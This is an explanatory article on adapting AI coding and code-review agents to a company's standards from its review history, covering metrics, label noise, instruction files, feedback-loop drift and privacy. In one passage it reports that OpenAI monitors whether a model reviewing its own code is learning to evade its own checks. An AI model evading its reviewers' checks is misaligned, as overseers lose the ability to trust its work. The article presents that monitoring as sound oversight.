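# Adapting AI coding agents to an organisation's standards from its code review history

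## What a code review history contains and which parts of an agent can change

In code review, software engineers read one another's proposed changes before those changes enter their shared code. Many companies do this on a platform such as GitHub, which keeps the proposed code, the objections, the replies, the corrected version and the decision. After a few years, a company may have thousands of these exchanges, which together form a detailed record of what its engineers accept and what they send back.

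Language models now both write and review code changes. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs tools and proposes changes, while a reviewing agent is one that comments on proposed changes. By 2026, Copilot alone accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. These agents have general habits from their training, so a company that wants them to follow its own standards has to supply those standards. An adaptation is any lasting change to an agent's behaviour that an organisation makes using its own records.

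Automated tests cover only part of what a company wants. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which project maintainers reviewed changes written by five language models for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. The changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that a change can work and still break a project's rules for contributors, which are scattered across its files and history.

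An invented payments company wants its agents to learn one standard from the 12,000 review comments its engineers have written. The standard is that a retried payment request must reuse its idempotency key, a unique string that an app attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a second copy. If a customer pays £40 and the server's reply is lost after it charges the card, the app tries again. The server returns the first result without charging again if the retry has the same key, but a new key makes it treat the request as a second purchase, and the customer pays £80. The mistake is easy to make because it takes only one misplaced line, which generates the key inside the retry loop instead of above it. A test that never simulates a lost reply will pass whether or not the code has this mistake.

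### One pull request from proposal to revert

An engineer at the company rewrites the code that sends card payments. She saves her work as a commit, a snapshot with its own identifier, and opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes for others to review before anyone merges them into the shared code. Reviewers see the changes as a diff, which marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The diff is divided into blocks called hunks, which include a few unchanged lines around each edit. At this point the record contains her description of the changes, her commits and the diff.

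A colleague notices the key inside the loop and attaches a comment to that line: "New key on every retry. We'd charge twice if the first reply is lost." According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments*, the platform stores the text with his account name, the file and line, the surrounding hunk, the commit identifier, and the times the comment was written and last updated. Review comments are good raw material because each objection comes with the code that provoked it. However, people with write permission can edit or delete comments, so exports made a year apart may differ.

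She replies that the payment provider surely detects duplicates. He answers that it detects them only by key. Each reply includes a pointer to the comment it answers, and his reply gives the reason for the standard, which was only implied in the first comment. She then moves the line above the loop and pushes a second commit. GitHub may now label the comment "outdated" because the line under it has changed, whether or not the change fixed anything.

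Reviewers also submit a decision, which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve, or request changes. Administrators can require approvals before a merge, and a CODEOWNERS file can route a change to the people responsible for that code. If a pull request changes substantially after an approval, the reviewer can dismiss the approval, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that the pull request then needs a new review before the merge. Eventually, someone merges or abandons the pull request.

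A company might find, three weeks after merging a change, that payments from an old version of its app are failing, and an engineer reverts the change. On GitHub, a revert is a new pull request that undoes the original merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*. The original pull request still shows an approval and a merge, so anyone who studies it alone will count it as a success.

During 2026, agents began to leave the same sorts of record as people. Since 1 September, Copilot has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview that is off by default and that an administrator must turn on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, advises teams to talk to somebody outside the development department first, since an AI's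 approval can then formally clear the way for a merge. Two smaller changes help anyone who mines the history. In August, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that people can give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) added a way to identify Copilot's output through the API, so that a company can separate it from what its own staff wrote.

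### One history for two agents

Both agents can learn from the exchange about the key. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) labels the submitted code C1, the reviewer's comment R and the revised code C2. A reviewing agent should write R after looking at the change that produced C1, and a coding agent should write C2 from C1 and R. Li and colleagues built training sets for both tasks from the same GitHub pull requests, plus a third for predicting whether a change needs any comment. They collected a triplet (C1, R, C2) whenever a later commit changed the lines under a comment, assuming that the comment had helped prompt the revision. They dropped cases where one comment matched several revisions or several comments matched one revision.

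A coding agent can also use the lesson earlier and write C2 the first time. *Learning to Commit* (2026) describes an agent that reflects on past commits in a repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history. The agent compares its own work with those commits and records the project's conventions in a memory for later tasks. At the payments company, the reviewing agent would flag a new key inside a retry loop, while the coding agent would put the key above the loop from the start.

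The coding agent and the reviewing agent often take their instructions from different files. In the code editor Cursor, the reviewing agent, Bugbot, loads only BUGBOT.md, while the coding agent loads a separate folder of rules, according to the forum thread *Does Bugbot respect .cursor/rules or only BUGBOT.md?* The fix suggested there is to link both to one shared document. Otherwise, the coding agent can write code that the reviewing agent rejects.

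Their permissions can differ too. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Ship, which uses one agent to review code, another to repair failing checks and answer feedback, and a third to approve changes under a policy that the team keeps in its repository. The repairing agent can't approve or merge changes. These limits are part of an adaptation's scope, which is the set of files, tasks, behaviours and permissions it may affect.

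A coding agent and its reviewer may not judge code independently, even when they have separate roles. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex coding agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Code changes followed 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues monitor this comparison for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They find the figures reassuring so far, but acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ in other ways.

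### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a reviewing agent finds faults. Precision is the share of its findings that are valid. Recall is the share of known faults that it finds. Suppose 16 pull requests at the payments company contained the retry fault last quarter, and the agent posted ten comments about it, eight of them correct. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/16, or 50%.

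People who want a single score often use F-beta, which combines precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the agent scores 0.62. The score drops to 0.54 with β = 2, which favours recall, and rises to 0.71 with β = 0.5, which favours precision. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that users can set β in ReviewBench, a GitHub benchmark of 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories.

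Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the faults. GitHub assembled its list from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. If a company builds its list only from old review comments, the list contains only faults that reviewers noticed, and an agent with perfect recall on it may still miss every fault the reviewers missed.

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, on the ground that engineers bypass a noisy reviewer. They weigh each comment by its expected value: the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. Write p for the chance of being correct, S for the saving, V for the checking and F for the false alarm. The comment is then worth posting when

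p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A double charge that would lead to 600 minutes of refunds and apologies justifies a comment if the probability p that the comment is correct is above about 2.5%. A spelling mistake that would waste 2 minutes never justifies one, because the threshold is above 100%. A single threshold for all comments will therefore suit some standards badly. The calculation also omits the slower harm of engineers no longer reading comments after many false alarms.

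In daily use, companies mostly watch the resolution rate, the share of an agent's comments that authors act on. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count the comments that authors address with a code change, and report 52.7%. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, had a language model judge whether each comment had been resolved by the merge, and reports 78.13% for Bugbot over 50,310 public pull requests, which is Cursor's figure for its own product. Zhao also goes too far in treating unresolved comments as false positives, because an author in a hurry may ignore a correct warning. A junior author may also act on a wrong one. The resolution rate is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality a company wants. It follows precision only loosely and doesn't account for faults the agent never commented on.

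### Four places to make the change

The payments company could put its lesson about keys into written instructions, retrieved material, a filter on the agent's output, or the model's weights.

Written instructions are the simplest of the parts that can change. An instruction file is a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents load before they start work. If somebody adds the line "Generate the idempotency key once, before the retry loop", the agent loads it on the next run. A line that a person or program derives from past review feedback is a learned rule. Instructions can also adjust how much an agent comments. Trębacz and colleagues traded precision against recall in their reviewer by changing the guidelines in its input. Where the instructions are stored matters a lot. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*,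 a Cursor customer complains that learned rules are stored in a web dashboard, outside the version history that covers the team's other rules, and may contradict those rules.

Retrieval means finding relevant past material and adding it to the model's input for the current task. When a new pull request touches payment retries, a search finds the old exchange about the key and gives it to the agent. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such research systems, including RAG-Reviewer, which supplies the most similar past pairs of code and review comment. The search is the weak point, because if the new code calls its loop "resend" and the search depends on the word "retry", the agent may never see the exchange. Products have also begun to keep memories, and Copilot can reuse a pattern from one review in later ones.

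A filter can remove some of an agent's draft comments before people read them. Copilot's cheapest review tier runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). A bug that only one of them spots can therefore be lost. The more expensive tiers add another reviewer that checks the findings and can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, this reviewer had reason to drop a crash warning because a different file already handled the case. By contrast, the filter in OpenCodeReview, an agent from Alibaba, Nanjing University and Peking University, sees only the diff, so that the first agent's reasoning can't influence it, and it removes only comments that the diff contradicts. These filters are general-purpose, but a company can adapt them by tuning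 the threshold, or training the checker, on which comments its own developers accepted. A filter that only removes comments can raise precision, but it can't catch faults that the agent missed.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and fine-tuning is further training that changes them. Trębacz and colleagues found that dedicated training for review improved results beyond what access to the repository and the ability to run code had achieved. However, nobody can read the weights to find a particular rule, such as one about idempotency keys. A supplier can also train its model on a customer's records without the customer setting up a training project. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began using prompts, code snippets and feedback from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users for training unless they opted out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI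 models starting April 2026*. The policy exempts business and enterprise customers.

| Place | Speed of change | Legibility to people | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Minutes; works from the next run | High: anyone can read the line | Easy in a repository, where the old text survives; harder in a dashboard without versions |
| Retrieved material | Minutes to hours | Entries are readable, but which one the search will pick is hard to foresee | Delete or correct the entry |
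| Output filter | Minutes for a threshold; days or more for a trained filter | Clear for a vote or written test, poor for a trained score | Switch it off; withheld comments are lost unless somebody logged them |
| Model weights | Days to weeks, with data preparation and testing | Very low | Earlier weights bring back the old behaviour, but good lessons from the same training go too |

Early research focused on training the model's weights. In 2022 Li, Duan and colleagues trained CodeReviewer, a model with 223 million parameters, on public pull requests in nine programming languages and tested it on projects outside its training data. It could learn what reviewers say in general, such as "This method should be private", but not what one company requires. *LLaMA-Reviewer* (2023) fine-tuned a larger, general language model. Other groups added retrieval of similar past reviews, and by late 2025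 OpenAI's reviewer could search a whole repository and run its code. By 2026 the focus had shifted to learning from individual repositories. *Learning to Commit* used a project's own commits, and Cursor reported that users had turned on learned rules for Bugbot in more than 110,000 repositories.

### The feedback loop

Once a product learns from each repository, its own output becomes part of what it learns from. The platform records how people respond to the agent's actions, and those records change the agent, which then affects later records.

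At the payments company, the reviewing agent warns about a new key in a retry loop. The author fixes it and gives the comment a thumbs-up. The company's software records that as a success and strengthens the rule. A month later the agent posts the same warning on code that fetches exchange rates, where no money moves and repeating the request does no harm. That code's author adds a key anyway, because that is quicker than arguing. The history now contains an accepted comment that supports a broader rule than anyone intended, and the next adaptation will learn from it. Drift is the cumulative movement of an agent's behaviour away from what its owners intended, and researchers have begun to study it in experiments.

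The loop can also remove evidence of a standard. If the coding agent learns to place the key correctly, reviewers stop writing about keys, and after a year the recent history contains no comments about them. A program that gives new comments more weight than old ones could then treat the standard as lapsed. Feedback is also lost when a reviewing agent stays silent. Copilot posts no comments in 29% of its reviews, so people have nothing in those reviews to mark with a thumbs-down.

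Some rounds of the loop may also happen without people. Copilot now reviews pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, when the reviewing agent at Anthropic keeps raising the same problem, the Claude Code team changes the instruction files or adds a lint rule (an automatic check on the text of the code). Engineers there still decide whether a repeated finding deserves a rule. If software makes that decision too, an agent's comment, another agent's fix and an automatic approval can look in the record much like agreement among three colleagues, unless the company has recorded which accounts belong to machines.

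## Turning review records into evidence of a standard

Most of the 12,000 comments at the payments company contain no standard. In them, reviewers thank people, ask questions, make jokes or argue about code that the team deleted two years ago. Before writing a rule for an agent, someone has to find the requests that reviewers keep making and check that the team still agrees with them.

### From 12,000 comments to 25 candidate rules

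The company first exports the review comments from its platform, each with the code it refers to, its replies, the commits that followed and the outcome of the pull request, because a comment like "same problem here" can't be understood on its own. It then records who wrote each comment and when, and marks bot accounts. Names are needed because ten comments from one person are weaker evidence of a standard than four comments from four people. When two requests contradict each other, the dates show which is newer.

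The company then removes the chatter, some of it with simple rules. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 76,190 comments on popular Python projects. They cut these to 67,458 by dropping comments such as those by bots, those under ten characters and short ones beginning "LGTM" (looks good to me). A language model then removed compliments, duplicates, remarks about whitespace and comments too vague to interpret, which left 48,027. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) also describes cleaning comments with a language model, using criteria that include clarity, conciseness and civility. A company looking for standards should be wary of filtering by civility, because a rude comment may state a rule more clearly than any other comment in its history.

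Obsolete comments are harder to find because they are as well written as current ones. A program can discard comments on deleted files or abandoned libraries, but recognising a convention that the team has dropped usually requires someone who was on the team at the time.

The remaining comments need grouping by what the reviewer wanted. "New key on every retry" and "move the UUID out of the loop" are the same request but share hardly any words. In a real example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a function would crash on malformed input. Their comments scored 0 out of 100 for shared phrases and about 55 for similarity of meaning, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). A language model can group comments instead, but it may merge too many. In another example from the paper,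 a reviewer wanted a text field without a length limit, while Claude Code suggested a higher limit, and a model acting as judge decided that the two had raised the same concern. A rule has to specify the fix, so a person should read several comments from each group before naming the group.

Next, the company counts how many different reviewers made each request and looks for replies in which somebody refused and gave a reason. It also has to set aside recent comments before the grouping starts, so that it can test whether the candidate rules match what reviewers ask for later using comments that didn't shape those rules. Splitting the comments by date is better than splitting them at random, because a random split could put parts of the same argument on both sides.

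With invented numbers, the whole process might look like this:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Export the comments written by people | 12,000 comments |
| Set aside the latest three months for testing | 10,200 comments |
| Remove chatter | 6,000 comments |
| Remove comments about deleted code and dropped conventions | 4,500 comments |
| Group comments that make the same request | 600 requests |
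| Keep requests from at least three reviewers on at least five pull requests | 90 requests |
| Refer disputed requests to the team | 55 requests |
| Drop whatever a formatter or lint rule already enforces | 25 candidate rules |

Requiring three reviewers favours common faults over serious ones. If a security engineer is the only person who notices card numbers in log files, the process discards her request even if she has raised it twice. The company should therefore restore such requests when an incident report or a named specialist supports them.

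### What people's responses measure

Companies count reviewers' requests to see what reviewers care about. Because the counts don't show whether the requests were right, companies also look at how people responded to them, particularly when an agent wrote the comment.

Reactions to review comments are easy to collect, but many people never leave one, and those who do may be responding to the tone. An author can give a thumbs-up out of politeness to a comment he doesn't intend to follow, or a thumbs-down to a correct warning because he is annoyed by how many the agent has already left on the same pull request.

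Replies are more useful because they can include reasons. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers replied to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing agent. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer replied that the team didn't plan to add any during the prototype phase. A program that counts this reply as a rejection could conclude that the team doesn't want error handling, but the developer only said it was too early and might welcome the same comment a month later.

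A code change after the comment is stronger evidence, since the author has to do some work to make it. Researchers, including a team at Atlassian, have often treated such a change as acceptance. But it measures compliance, so it shares the resolution rate's weakness that authors sometimes act on wrong comments. It also misses some agreement. Lin and colleagues found that some developers accepted a suggestion by opening a ticket or a separate pull request, which a program that looks only for later commits would record as a failure.

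When a person comments on something the agent missed, the company gets evidence about the agent's recall that it can't get from the agent's own comments. These human comments may also be the best source of local standards. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, agents often commented on different aspects of the code than human reviewers did, and all the agents together solved only around 40% of the tests built from the human reviewers' concerns. However, a comment on something the agent missed can also reflect the reviewer's taste. People may also stop looking for problems they trust the agent to check for, which would make its misses appear to fall.

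Reverts are evidence of real trouble, but often not the kind that shows whether a review decision was right. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team at Anthropic aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. That is a reasonable limit for a whole review process, but a revert is much weaker evidence about a single comment or approval. A team may revert good code because a product launch slipped, and may fix bad code with a new change instead of reverting it. Recent approvals also look better than older ones because their faults have had less time to appear.

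A company can't treat a line without a comment as a line that its reviewers approved. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had six language models look for further problems in 200 reviewed pull requests from 50 popular repositories, and asked 80 experienced engineers to check the results. The original reviews accounted for 391 of the 1,505 confirmed issues, or 26%. Every pull request had at least three comments on particular lines, so reviewers hadn't simply approved the changes. They may have missed some of the other 1,114 issues, and seen others but thought them too small to mention.

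### Why an accepted comment may still be wrong

Suppose the company's reviewing agent posts 1,000 comments, half of them right, and that authors act on 80% of the right comments and 30% of the wrong ones. They act on 400 right comments and 150 wrong ones, so 73% of the acted-on comments are right. Of the 450 comments they ignore, 100 (22%) are right.

If the company labels every acted-on comment "good" and every ignored comment "bad", 250 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. Errors of this kind are called label noise. Write q for the share of comments that are right, a for the share of right comments that authors act on, and b for the share of wrong ones:

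share of acted-on comments that are right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The share of acted-on comments that are right depends heavily on q. If only a fifth of the agent's comments were right, and authors behaved exactly as before, 40% of the acted-on comments would be right. The same response from an author is therefore weaker evidence that a comment was right when the agent is less accurate.

The gap between a and b also matters. Suppose a coding agent, rather than a person, answers the comments and changes its code after 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. If q is again one half, 51% of the comments it acts on are right, which is barely better than chance. A company that lets agents resolve comments should exclude those cases from its evidence, or at least count them separately.

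Repeated requests give stronger evidence of a standard if people judge them independently. Each author who acts on a request multiplies the odds that it is right by a/b, which is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After three authors, odds of 1 to 1 become about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. But if all three complied only because the platform blocked merging otherwise, the second and third add almost no evidence.

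A company can estimate its own figures by asking two engineers to judge a random sample of comments without seeing how the code authors responded. With 100 acted-on comments in the sample, an estimate of 73% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the labels are usable, and checking a sample is much cheaper than finding out after training on them.

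### How much noise researchers have found

Public review data contains many comments that don't clearly request a change. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, examined 270 random comments from the training data that Li, Duan and colleagues assembled for CodeReviewer. They called a comment valid if it clearly requested an improvement to the code, and noisy if it was vague or requested no change. They judged 98 of the 270 (36%) noisy, even though Li, Duan and colleagues had already cleaned the data with rules and a trained classifier.

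The two categories were hard to tell apart. On the first 50 comments, the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences, and one annotator then labelled most of the remaining comments. One of their examples of a noisy comment is "Why do we have this flag?", which is a poor training example for a model that should propose fixes. But inside a company, the same question is often a polite way of telling somebody to remove the flag, so a person looking for standards might want to keep the comment.

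Liu and colleagues also used language models for the cleaning. Depending on the model and its instructions, 66% to 85% of the comments kept were valid. Since 64% of the sample was valid before cleaning, the weakest setup hardly improved on keeping everything. But models trained on the cleaned data wrote comments closer to those of human reviewers, even though the cleaned sets were 25% to 66% smaller than the original.

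Developers may reject a comment even when it is clear. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply from a developer, across 239 open-source repositories. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The study left out every comment without a reply, though, and CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments on those projects. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just fix the code. The 17,500 rejections are 5.3% of all the comments, and nobody knows what developers thought of the 301,620 that they didn't answer. Pan and colleagues cite the 56.3% as the share of agent-generated reviews that developers rejected, without mentioning that the study excluded unanswered comments.

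The labelling may also inflate the number. Lin and colleagues labelled 297 comments by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest, after it reached a kappa of 0.74 against their labels. They told it to mark a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed or tagged another person, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would count as having rejected it.

The reasons for rejection are more useful than the total. In 58% of rejections, the comment was invalid because it described a fault that didn't exist, repeated something already dealt with, or had nothing to do with the pull request. In the other 42%, it was technically valid but conflicted with a deliberate compromise or the developer's preferences. The share of rejected comments that were technically valid grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month over two years. Among rejected comments about maintainability, conflicts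 with a team's practices already outnumbered invalid suggestions. So as reviewing agents improve technically, knowledge of local standards should account for more of what they still lack.

Pan and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the technical claim in a comment is true. They examined 1,031 human comments from ten popular repositories by hand and excluded those they couldn't assess reliably. Of the rest, 764 were correct and 65, or about 8%, were incorrect. This is a much better record than the CodeRabbit figures suggest for an agent, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different projects and tests.

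To get enough wrong comments for a benchmark, Pan and colleagues made 370 more by altering correct ones. They reversed a statement, named the wrong function, or moved the comment to a different place in the code. They then gave models access to the repository and asked whether each comment was trustworthy. GPT-5.5 caught 9% of the wrong comments in the test set, Claude Opus 5 caught 12%, and GLM-5.3, the best of the general models, caught 21%. A model the researchers trained for the task caught 38%.

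This weakness is hard to see in the overall accuracy figure. GLM-5.3 scored 70%, but a program that answered "trustworthy" every time would score 64%. Most of the wrong comments were artificial, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Still, a company shouldn't expect a language model to find the false claims in its review history without help. People need to check at least the comments that support a candidate rule.

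### One team's history

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), a former engineering manager, describes trying the whole process on a team she knew. She wanted an automatic check that a pull request would have to pass before a colleague spent time on it. She used Claude models to collect 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve reviewers from more than 1,700 pull requests over about 20 months. One agent per reviewer looked for patterns in what that person flagged, and another agent merged the around 300 patterns they found into 67 themes.

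The result was 57 proposed checks. Of these, 26 were automatic checks such as lint rules, 11 were style rules, 8 concerned tests, and 12 required the judgement of a reviewing agent or a person. A further 16 norms had each met resistance from at least one author, and Claude recommended not enforcing them mechanically.

She then had agents apply the checks to about 500 recent pull requests, as the first reviewer saw them. More than half failed at least one check. The agents found about 700 issues, of which people and the team's existing review bots had raised only 29%. Together they had caught 75% of the judgement issues but only 10% of those suited to automatic checks. The 75% is probably too high, as Cate acknowledges, because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments and the agents could see the review history. Holding back the latest period avoids this problem.

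The reviewers were also inconsistent. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem on one pull request and let the same problem through on another. Individual reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the issues in the pull requests they reviewed. Because 92% of pull requests had only one human reviewer, there was usually no other person to catch the issues that reviewer missed.

Her most surprising result is that lines with issues everyone missed were touched by later fixes only slightly more often than expected. She had Claude look for a later bug fix, hotfix or revert that changed the same lines. It found one for 20 of the 345 issues it could trace, while about 17 would be expected in comparable new code. The difference could easily be chance, and only about half of the 20 fixes had any plausible connection to the check. So a team can ask for something hundreds of times without any evidence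 that it prevents bugs. The follow-up lasted between 2 and 42 days, and she notes that it couldn't measure slower effects, such as code becoming harder to change.

### Why the history is not the standard

Some of the requests Cate found were shared among reviewers, such as removing dead code, but others depended on who was reviewing. The architectural rule that came up most often was dependency injection, which requires code to receive the components it uses from outside instead of creating them, yet only half the reviewers ever raised it. If an agent learns that rule from the history, it will enforce the opinion of one half of the team on the other half. That may be right, but someone on the team ought to decide whether the rule should apply to everyone.

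Review comments can also reflect conventions that a team has dropped. Suppose the payments company used to retry failed requests every two seconds, and its reviewers wrote 40 comments asking for that interval. After an outage, the team decided that each wait should be longer than the last, and reviewers have since written six comments asking for this. Anyone who only counts comments will conclude that the company still wants two seconds. Giving recent comments more weight could undervalue well-followed standards, which attract few new comments. The company does better to use the comments as a lead and look for the decision itself in a design document or the outage report.

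Reviewers may also treat some authors differently from others. Murphy-Hill, Jaspan and colleagues (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that how much pushback authors at Google received varied with all four characteristics. If reviewers examine some people's code more severely, the record will contain more complaints about those people's habits, and an agent trained on it may look for those habits in everyone's code. It may also learn little about faults that reviewers forgive in a popular colleague's work.

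A company can test for this without collecting demographic details by applying a candidate rule to a random sample of merged code and counting who breaks it. If senior engineers break the rule as often as new recruits, but only the recruits get comments, the team has been enforcing it selectively. The team can then decide whether to apply the rule to everyone or drop it.

### Who may contribute, and what else the data reveals

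The company has to decide whose comments count. The people listed in CODEOWNERS for the payment code know more about retries than a visitor from the marketing website team. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes training methods that use each reviewer's past authoring and reviewing as a signal of quality. It makes sense to give experienced reviewers' comments more weight, but not to exclude everyone else's. The longest-serving reviewers are also the most likely to defend conventions that the team has outgrown, and a new colleague may be the first to notice a fault that everyone else has got used to.

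Strangers can comment on public repositories, so the company needs a stricter limit there on whose comments it uses. Copilot's memory feature sets such a limit by requiring write permission. Review records can contain hostile text, so the company should treat every comment as untrusted until someone responsible has checked what was derived from it.

The same analysis of review comments that finds a team's standards can also rank the employees who wrote them, and Cate shows that this takes little extra work. Claude identified the team's strongest reviewers for her and pointed out some who were thorough but inclined to nitpick. Her results included a catch rate for each reviewer, and she says she would have loved such data when she ran large organisations. A manager at the payments company could easily put a similar chart into an annual appraisal.

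That would be unfair as well as intrusive. A reviewer who takes the difficult pull requests may catch a smaller share of the faults in them than a colleague who takes the easy ones. If reviewers criticise some authors more than others, those authors would also look worse in the data. Employees who suspect this use will move their honest objections to private messages, and the company will lose the record it hoped to learn from.

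The law may forbid a company to reuse review comments as evidence of its standards, or make doing so difficult. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a comment linked to an identifiable employee is personal data, and an employer that collects it for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one. In Germany, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. A company should settle these questions before it exports its review records.

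The company can also keep less personal data. The records need to show that four different people made a request, but the team rarely needs their names after that. The company can replace names with random codes when it exports the comments, let only a couple of people see the key, and delete the key once the team has settled its disputes. The codes alone won't make the data anonymous, since colleagues recognise one another's style and anyone can search the repository for a quoted sentence. The finished rule should therefore include a reason and a date, but no quotation from the engineer whose view was rejected.

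## Writing review lessons down as rules

The payments company now has 25 candidate rules. Each is a group of similar comments with a label such as "reuse the key on retries". The label alone is of little use to an agent, so somebody has to turn it into an instruction that applies to the right code and no other.

### From a comment to a rule

Many comments correct slips that probably won't happen again, such as a wrong variable name, and these don't need a rule. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a system at Microsoft in which the engineer who receives a comment decides whether to write a rule by asking, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" The mistake at the payments company plausibly would, because the code also retries refunds and subscription renewals, and anyone who writes a retry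 loop can put the key inside it.

The engineer then states what the code must do. "Generate the idempotency key once, before the retry loop" would have fixed the original pull request, but it is too narrow as a rule. If the app crashes after the first attempt and tries again when it restarts, it generates a new key before entering the loop again, and the customer still pays twice. The company wants all attempts at one payment to share one key, wherever the code makes those attempts.

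He et al. divide a norm into four parts: the required behaviour, the files it governs, the condition under which it applies, and any exception. The condition and exception matter because a reviewing agent that learns only "retries need a key" will ask for one on exchange-rate requests too. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions, adds a useful test of whether a rule is worded well enough for a judge to mark it as passed, failed or not applicable. "Handle retries carefully" fails that test because two engineers could disagree about whether a change obeys it.

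The full rule could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PAY-07 |
| Constraint | Create one idempotency key for each payment, save it with the payment before the first attempt, and send the same key with every retry. |
| Files | Everything under `src/payments/`, and any other code that calls the payment provider |
| Condition | The request moves money (a charge, refund or renewal) and the code may send it more than once. |
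| Exceptions | Requests that only read data, such as exchange rates, need no key. If the customer changes the amount or starts a new purchase, create a new key. |
| Reason | The server's reply can get lost after it charges the card. A retry with a new key then charges the customer again. |
| Check | A test discards the first reply, lets the code retry, and finds exactly one charge. |
| Origin | Comment on the pull request that rewrote card payments, 12 March 2026 |
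| Owner | Payments team |

The rule belongs in a file that agents load automatically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents opened a project's separate policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them. Agents could easily leave a rule on a wiki page unread too. Many projects already link the files for different agents to one shared text. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of popular GitHub repositories, found 2,388 with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md simply referred to AGENTS.md.

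### Eighteen rules at Microsoft

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty used their system on a platform of more than 35 services. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist before a person reviews the result. When an engineer accepts a review comment that describes a recurring kind of mistake, they add a rule to the instruction file, which every later session loads. Each rule has a number, a category, a scope, a constraint, a reason, a date and a link to its origin, much like PAY-07. It also gives the number of a matching checklist item, so the agent sees the rule before it writes code and again before it hands the code over.

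The file began with 5 behavioural rules and had 10 after one week, 16 after two and 18 after three, with none added in the fourth. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty interpret the slowdown as a sign that the rules had covered the most frequent mistakes. They may be right, but the fourth week had only two recorded sessions. Their description of the rules as the product of accepted human review is also too generous, since only 7 of the 18 came from human reviewers, while 4 came from automated review bots, 3 from production errors and 4 from what they call self-discovery.

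The central result is that none of nine kinds of mistake came back in 74 "session-exposures". Each session-exposure pairs one session with one kind of mistake that the team had already added a rule against. A session that took place after all nine rules were added therefore counts nine times, and all 74 exposures come from 11 sessions.

Suppose, generously, that the exposures were independent and the agent had the same chance p of making the mistake in each. The probability of no mistakes in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

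p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 74, this is about 4%. The result is much weaker for a single kind of mistake. The team had eight exposures for its rule about disposing of web clients, and zero in eight is compatible with a true rate of about 31%.

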